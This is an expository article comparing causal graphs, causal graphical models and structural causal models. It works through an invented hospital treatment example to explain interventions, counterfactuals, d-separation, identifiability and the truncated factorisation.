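# Causal graphs, causal graphical models and structural causal models: what each can represent

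## Three kinds of causal question and three kinds of model

A causal model is a mathematical description of what influences what in a system or population. Statisticians, epidemiologists, economists, computer scientists and philosophers use such models, often to work out what an action would do when they only have data on what happened without it. The geneticist Sewall Wright was drawing causal diagrams with arrows by 1921. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, the epidemiologist James Robins, and the philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines developed much of the modern theory from the 1980s onward.

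The models come in three types, and each specifies more than the one before. A causal graph consists of variables connected by arrows that represent direct influence. A causal graphical model adds, for each variable, the probability of each of its values given the values of its direct causes. A structural causal model replaces those probabilities with equations. Each equation computes one variable from its direct causes and a random input, and the probabilities follow from the equations.

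### Variables and probabilities

A random variable is a quantity that can take different values for different people or on different occasions. Capital letters stand for variables and small letters for their values. Let Z be the severity of a patient's illness, with Z=0 for mild and Z=1 for severe. P(Z=1) is the probability that a patient is severely ill, which we can read as the share of severe cases in a very large population. A variable's distribution gives the probability of each of its values. A joint distribution gives the probability of each combination of values of several variables.

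The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A|B), is the probability of A among the cases where B holds. It equals P(A and B) / P(B). For a fair die, the probability of a six given an even number is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. A and B are independent when learning one doesn't change the probability of the other, so that P(A|B) = P(A). Some things are independent only once a further fact is known. For example, open umbrellas and wet pavements tend to occur together, but if rain is the only reason they do, someone who already knows whether it is raining learns nothing more about the pavement from seeing umbrellas. Umbrellas and wet pavements are then independent conditional on rain.

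These definitions are symmetric, so if umbrellas are evidence of rain, rain is equally evidence of umbrellas. Causation, however, has a direction, which *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) illustrates with the same example. Open umbrellas suggest rain, but closing them does not stop it.

### Arrows, parents and order

A directed graph is a set of variables with arrows between some of them. It is acyclic if no path along the arrows leads from a variable back to itself, and a directed acyclic graph is usually called a DAG. The parents of Y are the variables with an arrow pointing straight into Y. A variable is an ancestor of Y if a path along the arrows leads from it to Y, and a descendant of Y if such a path leads from Y to it.

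Whether a cause counts as direct depends on which variables are in the graph, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) makes explicit. Suppose a drug affects recovery only through its concentration in the blood. A graph with just the drug and recovery has an arrow from one to the other. Adding blood concentration replaces that arrow with one from the drug to blood concentration and another from blood concentration to recovery, even though the biology is the same.

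Because an acyclic graph has no loops, we can always list its variables with every parent before its children. Such a list is called a causal order. Ancestral sampling generates artificial cases one variable at a time, following this order.

### A treatment that goes mostly to the sickest

This invented example has three yes-or-no variables. Z is severity, X is treatment (X=1 if the patient is treated) and Y is recovery (Y=1 if the patient recovers). Severity influences who gets treated, because doctors give the treatment mostly to patients with severe cases. Severity and treatment both influence recovery. So the arrows are Z→X, Z→Y and X→Y, the parents of Y are Z and X, and the only causal order is Z, X, Y.

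| | Mild (Z=0) | Severe (Z=1) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all patients | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of treatment | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Probability of recovery if untreated (X=0) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Probability of recovery if treated (X=1) | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The arrows alone are a causal graph. The arrows and the table together make a causal graphical model, because the table has a distribution for each variable given its parents. This is not yet a structural causal model, because there are no equations.

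This structure is common. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, give the example of a job-training programme in which education and motivation make people more likely to enrol and, whether or not they enrol, more likely to find work.

### Three questions about the same patients

Someone with the hospital's records might start by asking what share of the treated patients recovered. This is an observational question, and the share is written P(Y=1|X=1). It can be found without causal assumptions, by counting the treated patients and how many of them recovered.

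A health minister asks a different question, which is what share of patients would recover if we treated everyone. The recovery rate among treated patients in the records doesn't answer this, because those patients are mostly severe cases and "everyone" includes all the mild ones. Pearl writes the minister's quantity as P(Y=1|do(X=1)), where do(X=1) stands for an intervention that sets X to 1 from outside, whatever the doctors would have decided, and leaves the other processes unchanged. Wang and colleagues note that Robins had written the same idea as g=a in 1986, but "do" became the common notation. A randomised trial comes close to carrying out such an intervention, because a coin flip decides who gets the drug and severity no longer affects who is treated.

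The gap between the two quantities can be arbitrarily large. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) gives a hypothetical example in which two genes have the same strong correlation with a trait. Knocking out one gene reduces the trait because that gene is a cause of it, while knocking out the other has no effect because that gene only shares a cause with the trait. A biologist could not tell from the two correlations alone which gene is the cause.

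Suppose a particular patient received the treatment and recovered. Whether she would have recovered without it is a counterfactual question, which concerns a course of events that did not take place. Unlike the minister's question, which was about the whole population, this one is about a single patient, given everything already known about how her case went.

Potential outcomes are the notation for this. Y_1 is the outcome a patient would have if treated, and Y_0 is the outcome the same patient would have if untreated. In general, Y_x is the value Y would have if X were set to x. Y_1 and Y_0 are different variables, and every patient has a value for both. We observe Y_1 for treated patients and Y_0 for untreated ones, but never both for the same patient. The statistician Paul Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The question about the recovered patient becomes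 P(Y_0=1|X=1, Y=1), the proportion of treated patients who recovered that would also have recovered untreated.

The notation rests on two assumptions. The first is that "treated" means one definite thing. Wang and colleagues give obesity as the standard case where this fails. Diet, surgery and illness all change a person's weight but may affect the heart differently, so "the outcome if this person were not obese" has no single value. The second assumption is that one patient's outcome doesn't depend on who else gets treated, which is clearly false for vaccines.

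A counterfactual question in the strict sense involves the same patient under two settings at once, the treatment she received and no treatment. A potential outcome alone does not make a question counterfactual. For example, P(Y_1=1) is the share of patients who would recover if treated, which is the same quantity as P(Y=1|do(X=1)).

A bet from a textbook by Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, retold by Wang and colleagues, shows that interventional and counterfactual questions can have different answers. A player will win $10,000 for correctly calling a coin flip, but calls heads and loses. The interventional effect of calling heads rather than tails is zero, because either call wins half the time and a policy of always calling tails would earn no more. The counterfactual effect is $10,000, because the coin landed tails on this flip and calling tails would have won. The answers differ because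 only the counterfactual one uses the outcome of this flip.

The same structure appears in medicine, where a treatment can help on average and still harm a particular patient, such as Alice in the examples of *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (De Lara, 2025). A treatment that would have worked earlier may also fail now. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen describe a patient who got worse on treatment A. That failure might reveal a rare condition for which treatment B would have worked, but switching to B now could still fail because the patient's state may have changed after A.

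Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie call the three kinds of question the rungs of the ladder of causation. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses "layer", "rung" and "level" interchangeably, and pairs the rungs with seeing, doing and imagining.

### Which model for which question

Schölkopf and colleagues rank models by the questions one can answer with them. The lowest is a purely statistical model, a joint distribution with no causal interpretation, which is good for prediction as long as conditions stay the same. One can also predict the results of interventions with a causal graphical model, but answering counterfactual questions requires a structural causal model. The highest are physical models, usually differential equations that describe how a system develops over time. On whether each kind of model can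 be learned from data, they mark only the statistical model "yes" and give all the others a question mark.

That ranking omits causal graphs without numbers. Such a graph restricts which probabilities are possible, but on its own it doesn't determine a probability on any rung.

De Lara shows that every structural causal model without feedback loops and with independent random inputs has exactly one corresponding causal graphical model on the same graph, and that the two agree on every observational and interventional probability. The choice between them therefore matters only for counterfactual questions, which require the structural model.

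### The names are a mess

Writers on causality do not agree on what to call any of this. The main synonyms are these:

| Type | What it contains | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graph | Arrows only | Causal diagram, path diagram, causal DAG |
| Causal graphical model | A causal graph and a distribution for each variable given its parents | Causal Bayesian network, causal Bayes net, causal DAG model |
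| Structural causal model | An equation for each variable and a distribution over the random inputs | Functional causal model, nonparametric structural equation model |

Terms with several meanings cause more confusion than synonyms do. "Causal graph" often refers to all three types, perhaps because all three are drawn the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "causal model" for all three types, while Pearl has defined it as the structural type alone. Wang and colleagues point out that Pearl's textbook gives two definitions of "structural causal model", only one of which requires the random inputs to be independent of one another. The difference matters because a structural model uses dependent inputs to represent a hidden common cause, an unobserved variable that influences two or more of the observed ones. De Lara's matching result is for models with independent inputs.

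PyWhy's *Types of graphical causal models*, part of the documentation for the causal inference library DoWhy, uses "graphical causal model" as the umbrella term and lists structural causal models as one class under it. It also reserves counterfactual questions for a narrower class of "invertible" structural models, in which one can work back from a case's data to the exact value of its random input. This is a restriction of the library, since a fully specified structural model gives a probability for a counterfactual even when the data leave several input values open. *Applications of statistical causal inference in software engineering* (2022) classifies structural equation models as a type of graphical causal model, and graphical causal models as a type of Bayesian network. This is reasonable as a ranking by how much the modeller has to commit to, but it makes the structural model sound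 like a special case that contains less than the broader classes, when it contains more.

The word "counterfactual" wanders too. Many papers use it for any potential outcome, including the ones that only figure in interventional questions.

A DAG is a geometric object, and it has meaning only under a convention that somebody has to state. Under one common convention, the arrows encode only which variables are independent of which. Dawid (2024), in *What Is a Causal Graph?*, compares these arrows to the construction lines in an architect's plan, which are useful for the drawing but aren't there in the house. He regards it as a philosophical error when people then read the same arrows as causes without noticing that they have switched conventions.

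Answering a correspondent on his website, Pearl called the difference between the two richer types, causal Bayesian networks and structural equation models, "so minute" that he would not talk anyone out of either. He wrote that a modeller who likes to ask what factors determine a variable will end up with equations, and one who prefers to ask whether wiggling one variable would change the probability of another will end up with a network. This seems right as advice on drawing a diagram, but it helps less with counterfactual questions. *Causal graphs and counterfactuals*, a forum post, takes a causal graphical model (which it calls a "causal graph") with two yes-or-no variables and tries to work out what would have happened in a given case had the cause been different. The model's probabilities are not enough to determine this, because more than one set of underlying functions reproduces them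 and the answer depends on which set is chosen.

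## What a causal graph says without numbers

Without its table of probabilities, the hospital example is three arrows: Z→X, Z→Y and X→Y. Some people read these as a probabilistic graph, which is a compact list of which variables are independent of which. A single arrow then means nothing by itself. Others read them as a causal graph, which is a set of claims about what influences what. Going from one reading to the other requires an extra assumption, and much of the disagreement about causal graphs concerns that assumption.

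### Reading a graph as a list of independences

The hospital graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, so it implies no independences. We can get some by again adding the drug's concentration in the blood, B, as the only route from treatment to recovery. B is either high or low. The arrows are now Z→X, X→B, B→Y and Z→Y, with none between severity and blood concentration or between treatment and recovery.

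A distribution has the Markov property for a graph if each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. For this graph, that means severity doesn't help predict blood concentration among patients who had the same treatment, and treatment doesn't help predict recovery among patients with the same severity and blood concentration.

The property also has an algebraic form. For any distribution whatever,

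P(Z, X, B, Y) = P(Z) P(X|Z) P(B|Z, X) P(Y|Z, X, B),

because the right-hand side just multiplies conditional probabilities together in causal order. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the Markov property lets us drop everything except the parents from each term:

P(Z, X, B, Y) = P(Z) P(X|Z) P(B|X) P(Y|Z, B).

This is the factorisation of the distribution into parent-child terms. An unrestricted distribution over four yes-or-no variables has 15 free numbers, while the factorised one has nine. The graph determines which nine numbers are needed, but not their values.

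Further independences follow from these, and d-separation (the d is for "directional") is a rule for finding them. The rule concerns paths, which here are routes along the arrows in either direction, and it depends on how a path goes through the variables in the middle. The textbook *Causal Inference: What If* (Hernán and Robins, 2024) has an example of each case. Aspirin reduces platelet aggregation, which affects heart disease, so aspirin and heart disease are associated, but not among people with the same level of platelet aggregation. Smoking makes people more likely both to carry a lighter and to get lung cancer, so lighters and lung cancer are associated, but not among non-smokers.

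In the remaining case, conditioning on a variable creates an association instead of removing one. Suppose a gene variant and smoking both cause heart disease and have no other connection. Heart disease is a collider on the path between them because both arrows point into it. The variant and smoking are independent in the whole population, but among people with heart disease, those without the variant are more likely to smoke, because something else probably caused their illness. Looking only at people who take a diuretic for their heart disease has a similar effect, since taking it is a consequence of the collider.

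Knowing the value of the middle variable on a path blocks the path, unless that variable is a collider. A collider blocks the path by default and stops blocking it once we know its value or the value of one of its descendants. Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is blocked, and under the Markov property d-separated variables are independent.

Two paths connect severity (Z) and blood concentration (B). Conditioning on treatment (X) blocks the first, Z→X→B. The collider, recovery (Y), blocks the second, Z→Y←B, as long as we don't condition on Y. Z and B are therefore independent given X. If we look only at patients who recovered, the second path opens. Among treated patients who recovered, the severe cases would tend to have had higher blood concentrations than the mild ones, because severe cases with low concentrations would have been less likely to recover.

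Dawid uses an equivalent method called moralisation, which redraws the graph instead of using a rule about colliders. To check whether Z and B are independent given X, we keep only these three variables and their ancestors, which removes Y. We then draw a line between any two unconnected parents of the same child (there are none here) and erase all the arrowheads. This leaves Z–X–B, where every route from Z to B goes through X, so the answer is yes. If we also condition on Y, then Y stays in the graph and we draw a line between its parents, Z and B. That line is a route that avoids both X and Y, so the answer is no.

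D-separation finds every independence that a directed acyclic graph implies. Geiger and Pearl proved in *On the Logic of Causal Models* (2013, first presented in 1988) that for each such graph, there is a distribution with exactly the independences that d-separation finds.

### Different arrows, same independences

Graphs with different arrows can imply the same independences, in which case they are Markov equivalent. With three variables in a row there are four ways to point the arrows:

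| Graph | A and C | A and C, given B |
|---|---|---|
| A→B→C | Usually associated | Independent |
| A←B←C | Usually associated | Independent |
| A←B→C | Usually associated | Independent |
| A→B←C | Independent | Usually associated |

The first three are Markov equivalent, which means they imply the same independences. Testing for independences therefore can't tell them apart, however much data we have on how often A, B and C occur together. A could be a cause of C, an effect of C, or neither. In general, two graphs are Markov equivalent if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same "immoralities", where two variables with no arrow between them share a child.

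By this rule, the original hospital graph is equivalent to every other graph with an arrow between each pair of the three variables, including one where recovery causes treatment and both cause severity. As Wang and colleagues point out, a graph with no missing arrows, read probabilistically, is compatible with every distribution, so hospital records could never be evidence against the original graph.

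### Reading the same arrows as causes

Hernán and Robins use the same three-variable graph for disease severity, heart transplants and death, but read it causally. In their definition of a causal graph, a missing arrow from one variable to another means the first has no direct effect on the second, relative to the other variables in the graph. All common causes of any two variables in the graph must also be in the graph, even if they are unmeasured. Every variable is a cause of its descendants. *Causal Diagrams* (2017), a reference article, likewise requires a causal graph to include all common causes.

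Someone could now dispute what the hospital graph implies. It has no arrow from X to Z, which means that treatment doesn't affect severity. This is plausible if doctors record severity on admission. The graph also has no fourth variable, so it implies that nothing else influences both treatment and recovery. That would be false if richer patients were more likely to get the drug and also recovered more often because they ate better.

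An arrow is a weaker claim than a missing arrow. For Hernán and Robins, an arrow from X to Y means X directly affects Y for at least one individual, while a missing arrow means X directly affects Y for nobody. Which common causes a graph must include depends on how the data were generated. In a randomised trial, severity is not a common cause of treatment and outcome, so we could leave it out of the graph.

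Hospital records contain frequencies but not causes, so we need an assumption to connect them to a causal graph. The causal Markov assumption is that each variable is independent of everything it does not cause, given its direct causes. Under this assumption, the causal graph is also a probabilistic graph with the same arrows, so we can use d-separation on it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two different defences of the Markov assumption. Pearl derives it from the premises that each variable is a deterministic function of its parents and an unobserved random input, and that these inputs are independent of one another. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines treat it more as an empirical assumption about well-chosen, large-scale variables. They argue that many systems satisfy it, and that anyone who trusts a randomised trial already relies on a special case. When a coin flip decides who is treated,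 treatment and recovery share no cause, so if they are still associated, we conclude that treatment affects recovery. That conclusion follows only if causally unconnected variables are independent. This is a good argument for the special case, but someone could accept it and still doubt the assumption for a graph of twenty variables that nobody randomised.

The assumption can fail even when all the arrows are right. The most relevant cause for the hospital is coarse measurement. If severity comes in many degrees but the records only have "mild" and "severe", doctors may respond to differences within the severe group, and treatment will be associated with prognosis there. The assumption can also fail for variables that overlap in meaning, such as two exam totals that include the same paper, and for some pairs of measurements in quantum physics.

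The causal Markov assumption implies only independences. To infer a missing arrow from an independence in the data, we need its converse, faithfulness, which is the assumption that the distribution has no independences beyond those the graph implies. Hernán and Robins describe a population, half women and half men, in which a heart transplant raises the risk of death for women and lowers it by the same amount for men. Transplants and death are then independent even though the transplant affects everybody. Exact cancellations are rare, and Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved that in linear models the parameter values that produce them have measure zero. But researchers create them on purpose when they match treated and untreated patients on severity. In a finite sample, exact cancellations are hard to tell from near-cancellations, which Wang and colleagues warn can make up a substantial share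 of the possible distributions.

### The case for working with the graph alone

Epidemiologists often know that sicker patients get more treatment without knowing how much more. They can still draw a causal graph, because it doesn't require the sizes of effects. Hernán and Robins advise researchers to "draw your assumptions before your conclusions", so that colleagues can see, for example, that a study assumes wealth doesn't matter.

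A graph also lets us work out which effects we could compute from which data, before anyone collects the data. A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value in every model that fits the graph and the data. Wang and colleagues give a sufficient condition for identifiability, called the backdoor criterion, that applies to the minister's question about treating everyone. A backdoor path from X to Y is a path that starts with an arrow into X. The effect of X on Y is identifiable if we observe a set of variables that blocks all such paths and contains no descendants of X. In the hospital graph, the only backdoor path is X←Z→Y, and severity (Z) blocks it. If the records include severity, we can answer the minister's question from them by adjusting for it.

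Now suppose the records leave severity out, so that Z is a hidden common cause. Half of all patients in the original hospital are severe cases. Imagine a second hospital where this is also true, but where the doctors and the drug are different:

| | Original hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mild patients treated | 20% | 40% |
| Share of severe patients treated | 80% | 60% |
| Recovery of mild patients, untreated and treated | 60%, 80% | 56%, 54% |
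| Recovery of severe patients, untreated and treated | 20%, 40% | 46%, 44% |
| Recovery of all untreated patients | 52% | 52% |
| Recovery of all treated patients | 48% | 48% |

Both hospitals treat half their patients, so their records are identical when severity is not recorded, but the drug raises recovery by 20 percentage points in the first and lowers it by two in the second. The answer to the minister's question is therefore not identifiable from these records, and recording a million more patients in the same way would not change that. Adding an instrument, a variable that influences treatment and has no other connection to recovery, is not enough by itself. Wang and colleagues note that the average effect becomes identifiable only with further assumptions, for instance about how uniform the effect is.

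We can sometimes identify a causal effect despite a hidden common cause, and we can tell from the graph when this is possible. In another of Hernán and Robins's examples, doctors give aspirin to people with heart disease, and atherosclerosis, which nobody measured, causes both heart disease and stroke. The backdoor path from aspirin to stroke runs through heart disease and then atherosclerosis, so adjusting for heart disease is enough to block it. More generally, the ID algorithm takes a causal graph, including any unmeasured variables, and finds a formula for the effect of an intervention whenever the graph makes that effect identifiable.

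Researchers in causal discovery try to learn the graph itself from data. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines's PC algorithm takes the independences in a distribution and returns the class of Markov equivalent graphs that imply those independences. It assumes the causal Markov condition, faithfulness and no hidden common causes. Sometimes the class contains only one graph. For example, A→B←C is the only graph on these three variables that implies its pattern of independences, although graphs with hidden common causes can imply the same pattern.

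Knowing the order of variables in time helps a lot in learning causal structure from data. In an example from Hernán and Robins, A comes before B and B before C. All three are associated, and the only independence is between A and C given B. Faithfulness then rules out a direct effect of A on C, which would have left them associated given B. It also rules out a hidden common cause of B and C, because B would then be a collider between that cause and A, and conditioning on B would have made A and C associated. Since B comes before C, the only remaining explanation for their association is that B causes C. With unlimited data and assuming faithfulness, we can therefore show this effect and measure its average size without an experiment. Hernán and Robins say we cannot learn the causal structure this way from only two associated variables.

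### What the graph leaves out

The two hospitals in the table have the same causal graph. The graph has an arrow from X to Y whether the drug saves many lives or causes a few deaths, because it doesn't specify the size or sign of an effect. Infinitely many distributions are compatible with the same graph.

A causal graph also doesn't show how causes combine. Hernán and Robins give the example of a treatment and the quality of hospital care, both with arrows into death. The graph would be the same whether the treatment helped at every hospital, helped at good hospitals and harmed at bad ones, or had an effect only at bad ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a similar example of a gas grill, whose flame depends on the gas level multiplied by whether someone presses the igniter. The arrows alone don't show that both are necessary.

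A graph also usually can't show that some kinds of patient are missing from the data. If doctors treated every severe case, the data would contain no untreated severe patients, but the usual hospital graph would be the same. Identifiability results like the backdoor criterion therefore also require positivity, meaning that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each treatment.

### Where the arrows get their meaning

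Dawid warned against going from independences to causes at least as early as *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014), where he called it "a potentially dangerous move". Markov equivalence supports his warning, since A→B→C and A←B←C have the same meaning when read as lists of independences, so the direction of their arrows can't represent anything in the world. In *What Is a Causal Graph?* he applies the warning to causal discovery, much of which he thinks consists of finding independences, drawing a graph that represents them, and then treating that graph as if it had been causal all along.

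Definitions like Hernán and Robins's don't satisfy him either. To check whether such a graph is correct, we would need to know what "direct cause" and "common cause" mean without referring to the graph. He finds these concepts "woolly". He would rather define causation by how probabilities respond to interventions, and add nodes for the interventions to the graph so that the ordinary rules for independence also cover the causal claims.

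This criticism is right about people who change readings of a graph without noticing. It has less force against those who state the causal Markov and faithfulness assumptions and argue from them. Dawid himself says that such assumptions link graphs to causes. He doubts that we should accept them, but that is a question about evidence, not about what the arrows mean.

Hernán and Robins answer the charge of vagueness by taking each causal graph to represent an underlying model of potential outcomes, so an arrow is a claim about what would happen to somebody under different interventions. Because they already specify the interventions on the treatment, they consider Dawid's extra nodes "somewhat redundant". They concede that an ordinary graph can mislead by giving every variable the same status, when some, such as obesity, don't correspond to any well-defined intervention. Richardson and Robins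 (2023), in *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, come closer to Dawid's position. They share his wish for transparent and testable assumptions, and show that a slightly reformulated version of his graphs corresponds exactly to their own graphs of potential outcomes. Their framework also allows a weaker reading of a missing arrow, as no direct effect on the population's probabilities.

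So both sides can give arrows a definite meaning, but both do it with the concept of an intervention, which has problems of its own. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates them with an invented dialogue. Sofia is sure that A causes B. She tells Omar to test this by setting B to 5, which should leave A unchanged. Omar does something that sets B to 5, but A changes too. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well, and asks him to try again. Eventually he finds an action that sets B to 5 and leaves A unchanged, and she concludes that she was right, although the same procedure would have confirmed her claim even if B caused A.

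Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the problem is general. If an action counts as a given intervention exactly when its results match what the model predicts for that intervention, then every causal graphical model that fits the observational data passes every test. They also show that several plausible requirements, such as that an action which behaves like an intervention is that intervention, together imply this circular standard. To avoid it, we have to give up at least one of them and be explicit about which actions count as which interventions. In the hospital, the doctors and the minister might agree before a trial that assigning the drug by coin flip is an intervention on treatment and nothing else, and keep to that agreement even if the results contradict their graph.

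## Causal graphical models and the sampling of interventions

Suppose the doctors and the minister have agreed on which actions count as interventions on treatment. To work out what share of patients would recover under one of these interventions, they need probabilities as well as a causal graph. A causal graphical model consists of a causal graph and a probability distribution for each variable given the values of its parents.

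De Lara calls these distributions causal kernels. In the hospital example, severity has no parents and needs one number. Treatment needs two, for mild and severe patients, and recovery needs four. These are the seven numbers in the original hospital table. Multiplying them in causal order gives the probability of any combination of values:

P(Z, X, Y) = P(Z) P(X|Z) P(Y|Z, X).

For example, the probability that a patient is a severe case who gets the drug and recovers is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.16. The same calculation for the other combinations gives these expected numbers for 1,000 patients:

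| | Treated | Treated and recovered | Untreated | Untreated and recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 80 | 400 | 240 |
| Severe | 400 | 160 | 100 | 20 |
| All | 500 | 240 (48%) | 500 | 260 (52%) |

De Lara proves that every causal graphical model fixes exactly one joint distribution in this way, and that its conditional distributions of each variable given its parents are the ones we specified. So we can change one number in the hospital table without having to adjust the others to keep the model consistent.

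However, the joint distribution does not determine the model. The Markov equivalent graph in which recovery influences treatment and both influence severity is medically absurd, but with the right conditional probabilities it produces the same joint distribution.

### Ancestral sampling

We can also use the model to generate artificial patients, one variable at a time:

1. List the variables in a causal order, here Z, X, Y.
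2. Draw a value for the first variable from its distribution.
3. Go to the next variable, look up its distribution given the parent values already drawn, and draw a value from that.
4. Repeat step 3 until every variable has a value. This completes one patient.
5. Start again at step 2 for the next patient.

Suppose we draw Z and get a severe case. The probability of treatment is then 0.8. If the next draw assigns treatment, the probability of recovery is 0.4, and a final draw determines whether the patient recovers. The order matters because we can't look up a variable's distribution until we know the values of its parents.

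The probability of generating a particular kind of patient is the product of the probabilities at each step, which is the factorisation above. The frequencies therefore approach the joint distribution as the number of artificial patients grows. *Combinatorial Optimization by Learning and Simulation of Bayesian Networks* (2013) gives pseudocode for this method and credits it to Henrion, who proposed it in 1988 as "probabilistic logic sampling".

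Nothing so far requires the arrows to be causal. With the absurd model, we would draw recovery first, then treatment, then severity, and get the same population.

### Setting a value instead of drawing it

To sample from do(X=1), we follow the same steps, except that we set X=1 for every patient instead of looking up the probability of treatment and drawing a value. *Partially Specified Causal Simulations* (2023) describes this procedure as sampling in causal order, but interrupting the sampling at the variable we intervene on to set its value. The intervention doesn't affect severity, which we have already drawn. It does affect recovery, because we look up the probability of recovery using X=1.

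The formula for an intervention follows directly. Without the intervention, the chance of generating a patient with values z, x and y is P(z) P(x|z) P(y|z, x). When we set X, the middle step no longer involves chance, so its factor becomes 1 and drops out:

P(z, y|do(X=x)) = P(z) P(y|z, x).

Patients with any value of X other than x have probability zero. In general, we get the distribution after the intervention by multiplying the distributions of all variables except X, each given its parents, and using the value x wherever X is a parent. This is the truncated factorisation. Bareinboim and colleagues note that Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines call it the manipulation theorem and Robins calls it the G-computation formula.

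The minister only wants to know about recovery, so we add up the probabilities for mild and severe patients:

P(y|do(X=x)) = P(y|x, Z=0) P(Z=0) + P(y|x, Z=1) P(Z=1).

This is the adjustment formula for the hospital. If everyone gets the drug, the share who recover is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.60. If nobody gets it, the share is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.40.

An intervention can replace a variable's distribution with another one instead of fixing its value. Schölkopf and colleagues call this a "soft" intervention. A randomised trial does this when it replaces the treatment probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 with 0.5 for everyone. In the population we would then sample, 60% of treated patients and 40% of untreated patients recover, so a plain comparison of the two groups gives the minister's answer. De Lara also allows interventions that transform a value, such as halving whatever dose the doctor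 chose. This keeps the arrow from severity to treatment, because the halved dose still depends on severity.

Sampling from interventions is also a way to compare two causal models. *A Ladder of Causal Distances* (Peyrard and West, 2020) defines the distance between two models as the difference between their distributions under an intervention, averaged over many interventions. In one of the paper's examples, A is the daily intake of a drug and B is the gain in life expectancy. One model sets B to A plus noise, and the other sets B to minus A plus noise. If intake hardly varies in the data, the two models fit almost equally well. They also have the same graph, so measures that compare only graphs give a distance of zero. But to help people live longer, one would raise the dose under the first model and lower it under the second.

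### Why the comparison reverses

The drug raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points among mild patients and by 20 points among severe ones. In the records, though, treated patients recover less often than untreated ones, 48% against 52%. The recovery rate among treated patients is also an average over mild and severe cases, but with different weights:

P(y|x) = P(y|x, Z=0) P(Z=0|x) + P(y|x, Z=1) P(Z=1|x).

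Of the treated patients, 80% are severe cases, so their recovery rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.48. Only 20% of the untreated patients are severe cases, so their recovery rate is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52. The comparison mixes the drug's benefit with the disadvantage of being severely ill, and the disadvantage is slightly larger. Under an intervention, both averages use the shares of mild and severe patients in the whole population as weights.

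We can also get the interventional answer by reweighting the patients in the records. Comparing the two factorisations shows that P(z, y|do(X=x)) equals P(z, x, y) divided by P(x|z), the probability of the treatment the patient received. Only a fifth of mild patients got the drug, so each treated mild patient counts five times. Each treated severe patient counts 1.25 times. The table's 80 recoveries among treated mild patients become 400, and the 160 among treated severe patients become 200, for a total of 600 out of 1,000.

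Records can also make a harmful drug look good. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. Nearly all of the resistant patients have high blood pressure, and nobody else does. Doctors mostly give the drug to patients with high blood pressure. The drug ensures that resistant patients survive, but every other patient who takes it dies. Of those who take it in ordinary practice, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. If everyone took it, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did.

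In this example, blood pressure affects survival only through treatment, and nobody can record resistance. Adjusting for blood pressure still gives the correct 25% and 40%, because resistance influences the doctors' decisions only through blood pressure.

### What has to stay the same

We derived the truncated factorisation by changing one step and leaving the others alone. The result is right only if, in the real system, each variable's distribution given its parents is the same whether the parents took their values in the usual way or somebody set them.

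For the hospital, this means that 40% of severe patients who get the drug recover, whether a doctor chose it for them or the minister ordered it for everyone. That could easily be false. Doctors might choose the severe patients most likely to benefit, and then the 40% would not apply to the rest. Or treating everyone might overload the nurses, so that patients get the drug late.

The absurd model shows how much this assumption matters. Its arrow runs from recovery to treatment, so setting treatment does not change recovery, and the model gives a recovery rate of 50% under do(X=1) instead of 60%. The two models assign the same probability to every record, but they give different recovery rates under the intervention because they assume different distributions would stay the same.

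If the original model is right and everyone gets the drug, only the treatment step changes. In the absurd model's factorisation, several terms would have to change at once. The overall recovery rate would rise from 50% to 60%, and the share of severe cases among treated patients who recovered would fall from two-thirds to one-third. Schölkopf and colleagues conjecture that small changes in the world usually affect only a few of the causal distributions, but many of the terms in a non-causal factorisation.

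One of their examples uses the altitude and average temperature of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different distributions of altitude, but the distribution of temperature at a given altitude should be nearly the same in both, because the same physics produces it. We could therefore learn that distribution in Austria and reuse it in Switzerland. We couldn't reuse the distribution of altitude at a given temperature, because it isn't stable across the two countries.

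The idea comes largely from economics. Schölkopf and colleagues trace it to Trygve Haavelmo, who assumed that changing one equation in a system leaves the others unchanged. Herbert Simon used it to test causal order, taking the true order to be the one that remains invariant under the right sort of intervention.

### Putting the intervention in the graph

Dawid accepts that this assumption gives a graph a clear causal meaning, but he wants the graph itself to show that the assumption is being made. His augmented graphs do this with extra nodes. For treatment X, the extra node is the regime indicator F_X, which has an arrow into X and three settings. F_X=1 means that somebody gives the patient the drug, F_X=0 means that somebody withholds it, and F_X=∅ ("idle") means that the doctors decide as usual. X records which treatment the patient got, and F_X records how that treatment was assigned.

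F_X is not a random variable, because we assign no probability to the minister intervening. We can still say that recovery is independent of F_X, meaning that recovery has the same distribution in every regime. *Extended Conditional Independence and Applications in Causal Inference* (Constantinou and Dawid, 2015) develops the mathematics that makes such statements rigorous. It warns that even when the independence holds, a conditional distribution that is valid in one regime may not be valid in another. For example, when everyone in the hospital gets the drug, there are no untreated patients, so any recovery rate we wrote down for them would fit that regime. The same rate could be wrong in a regime where some patients go untreated.

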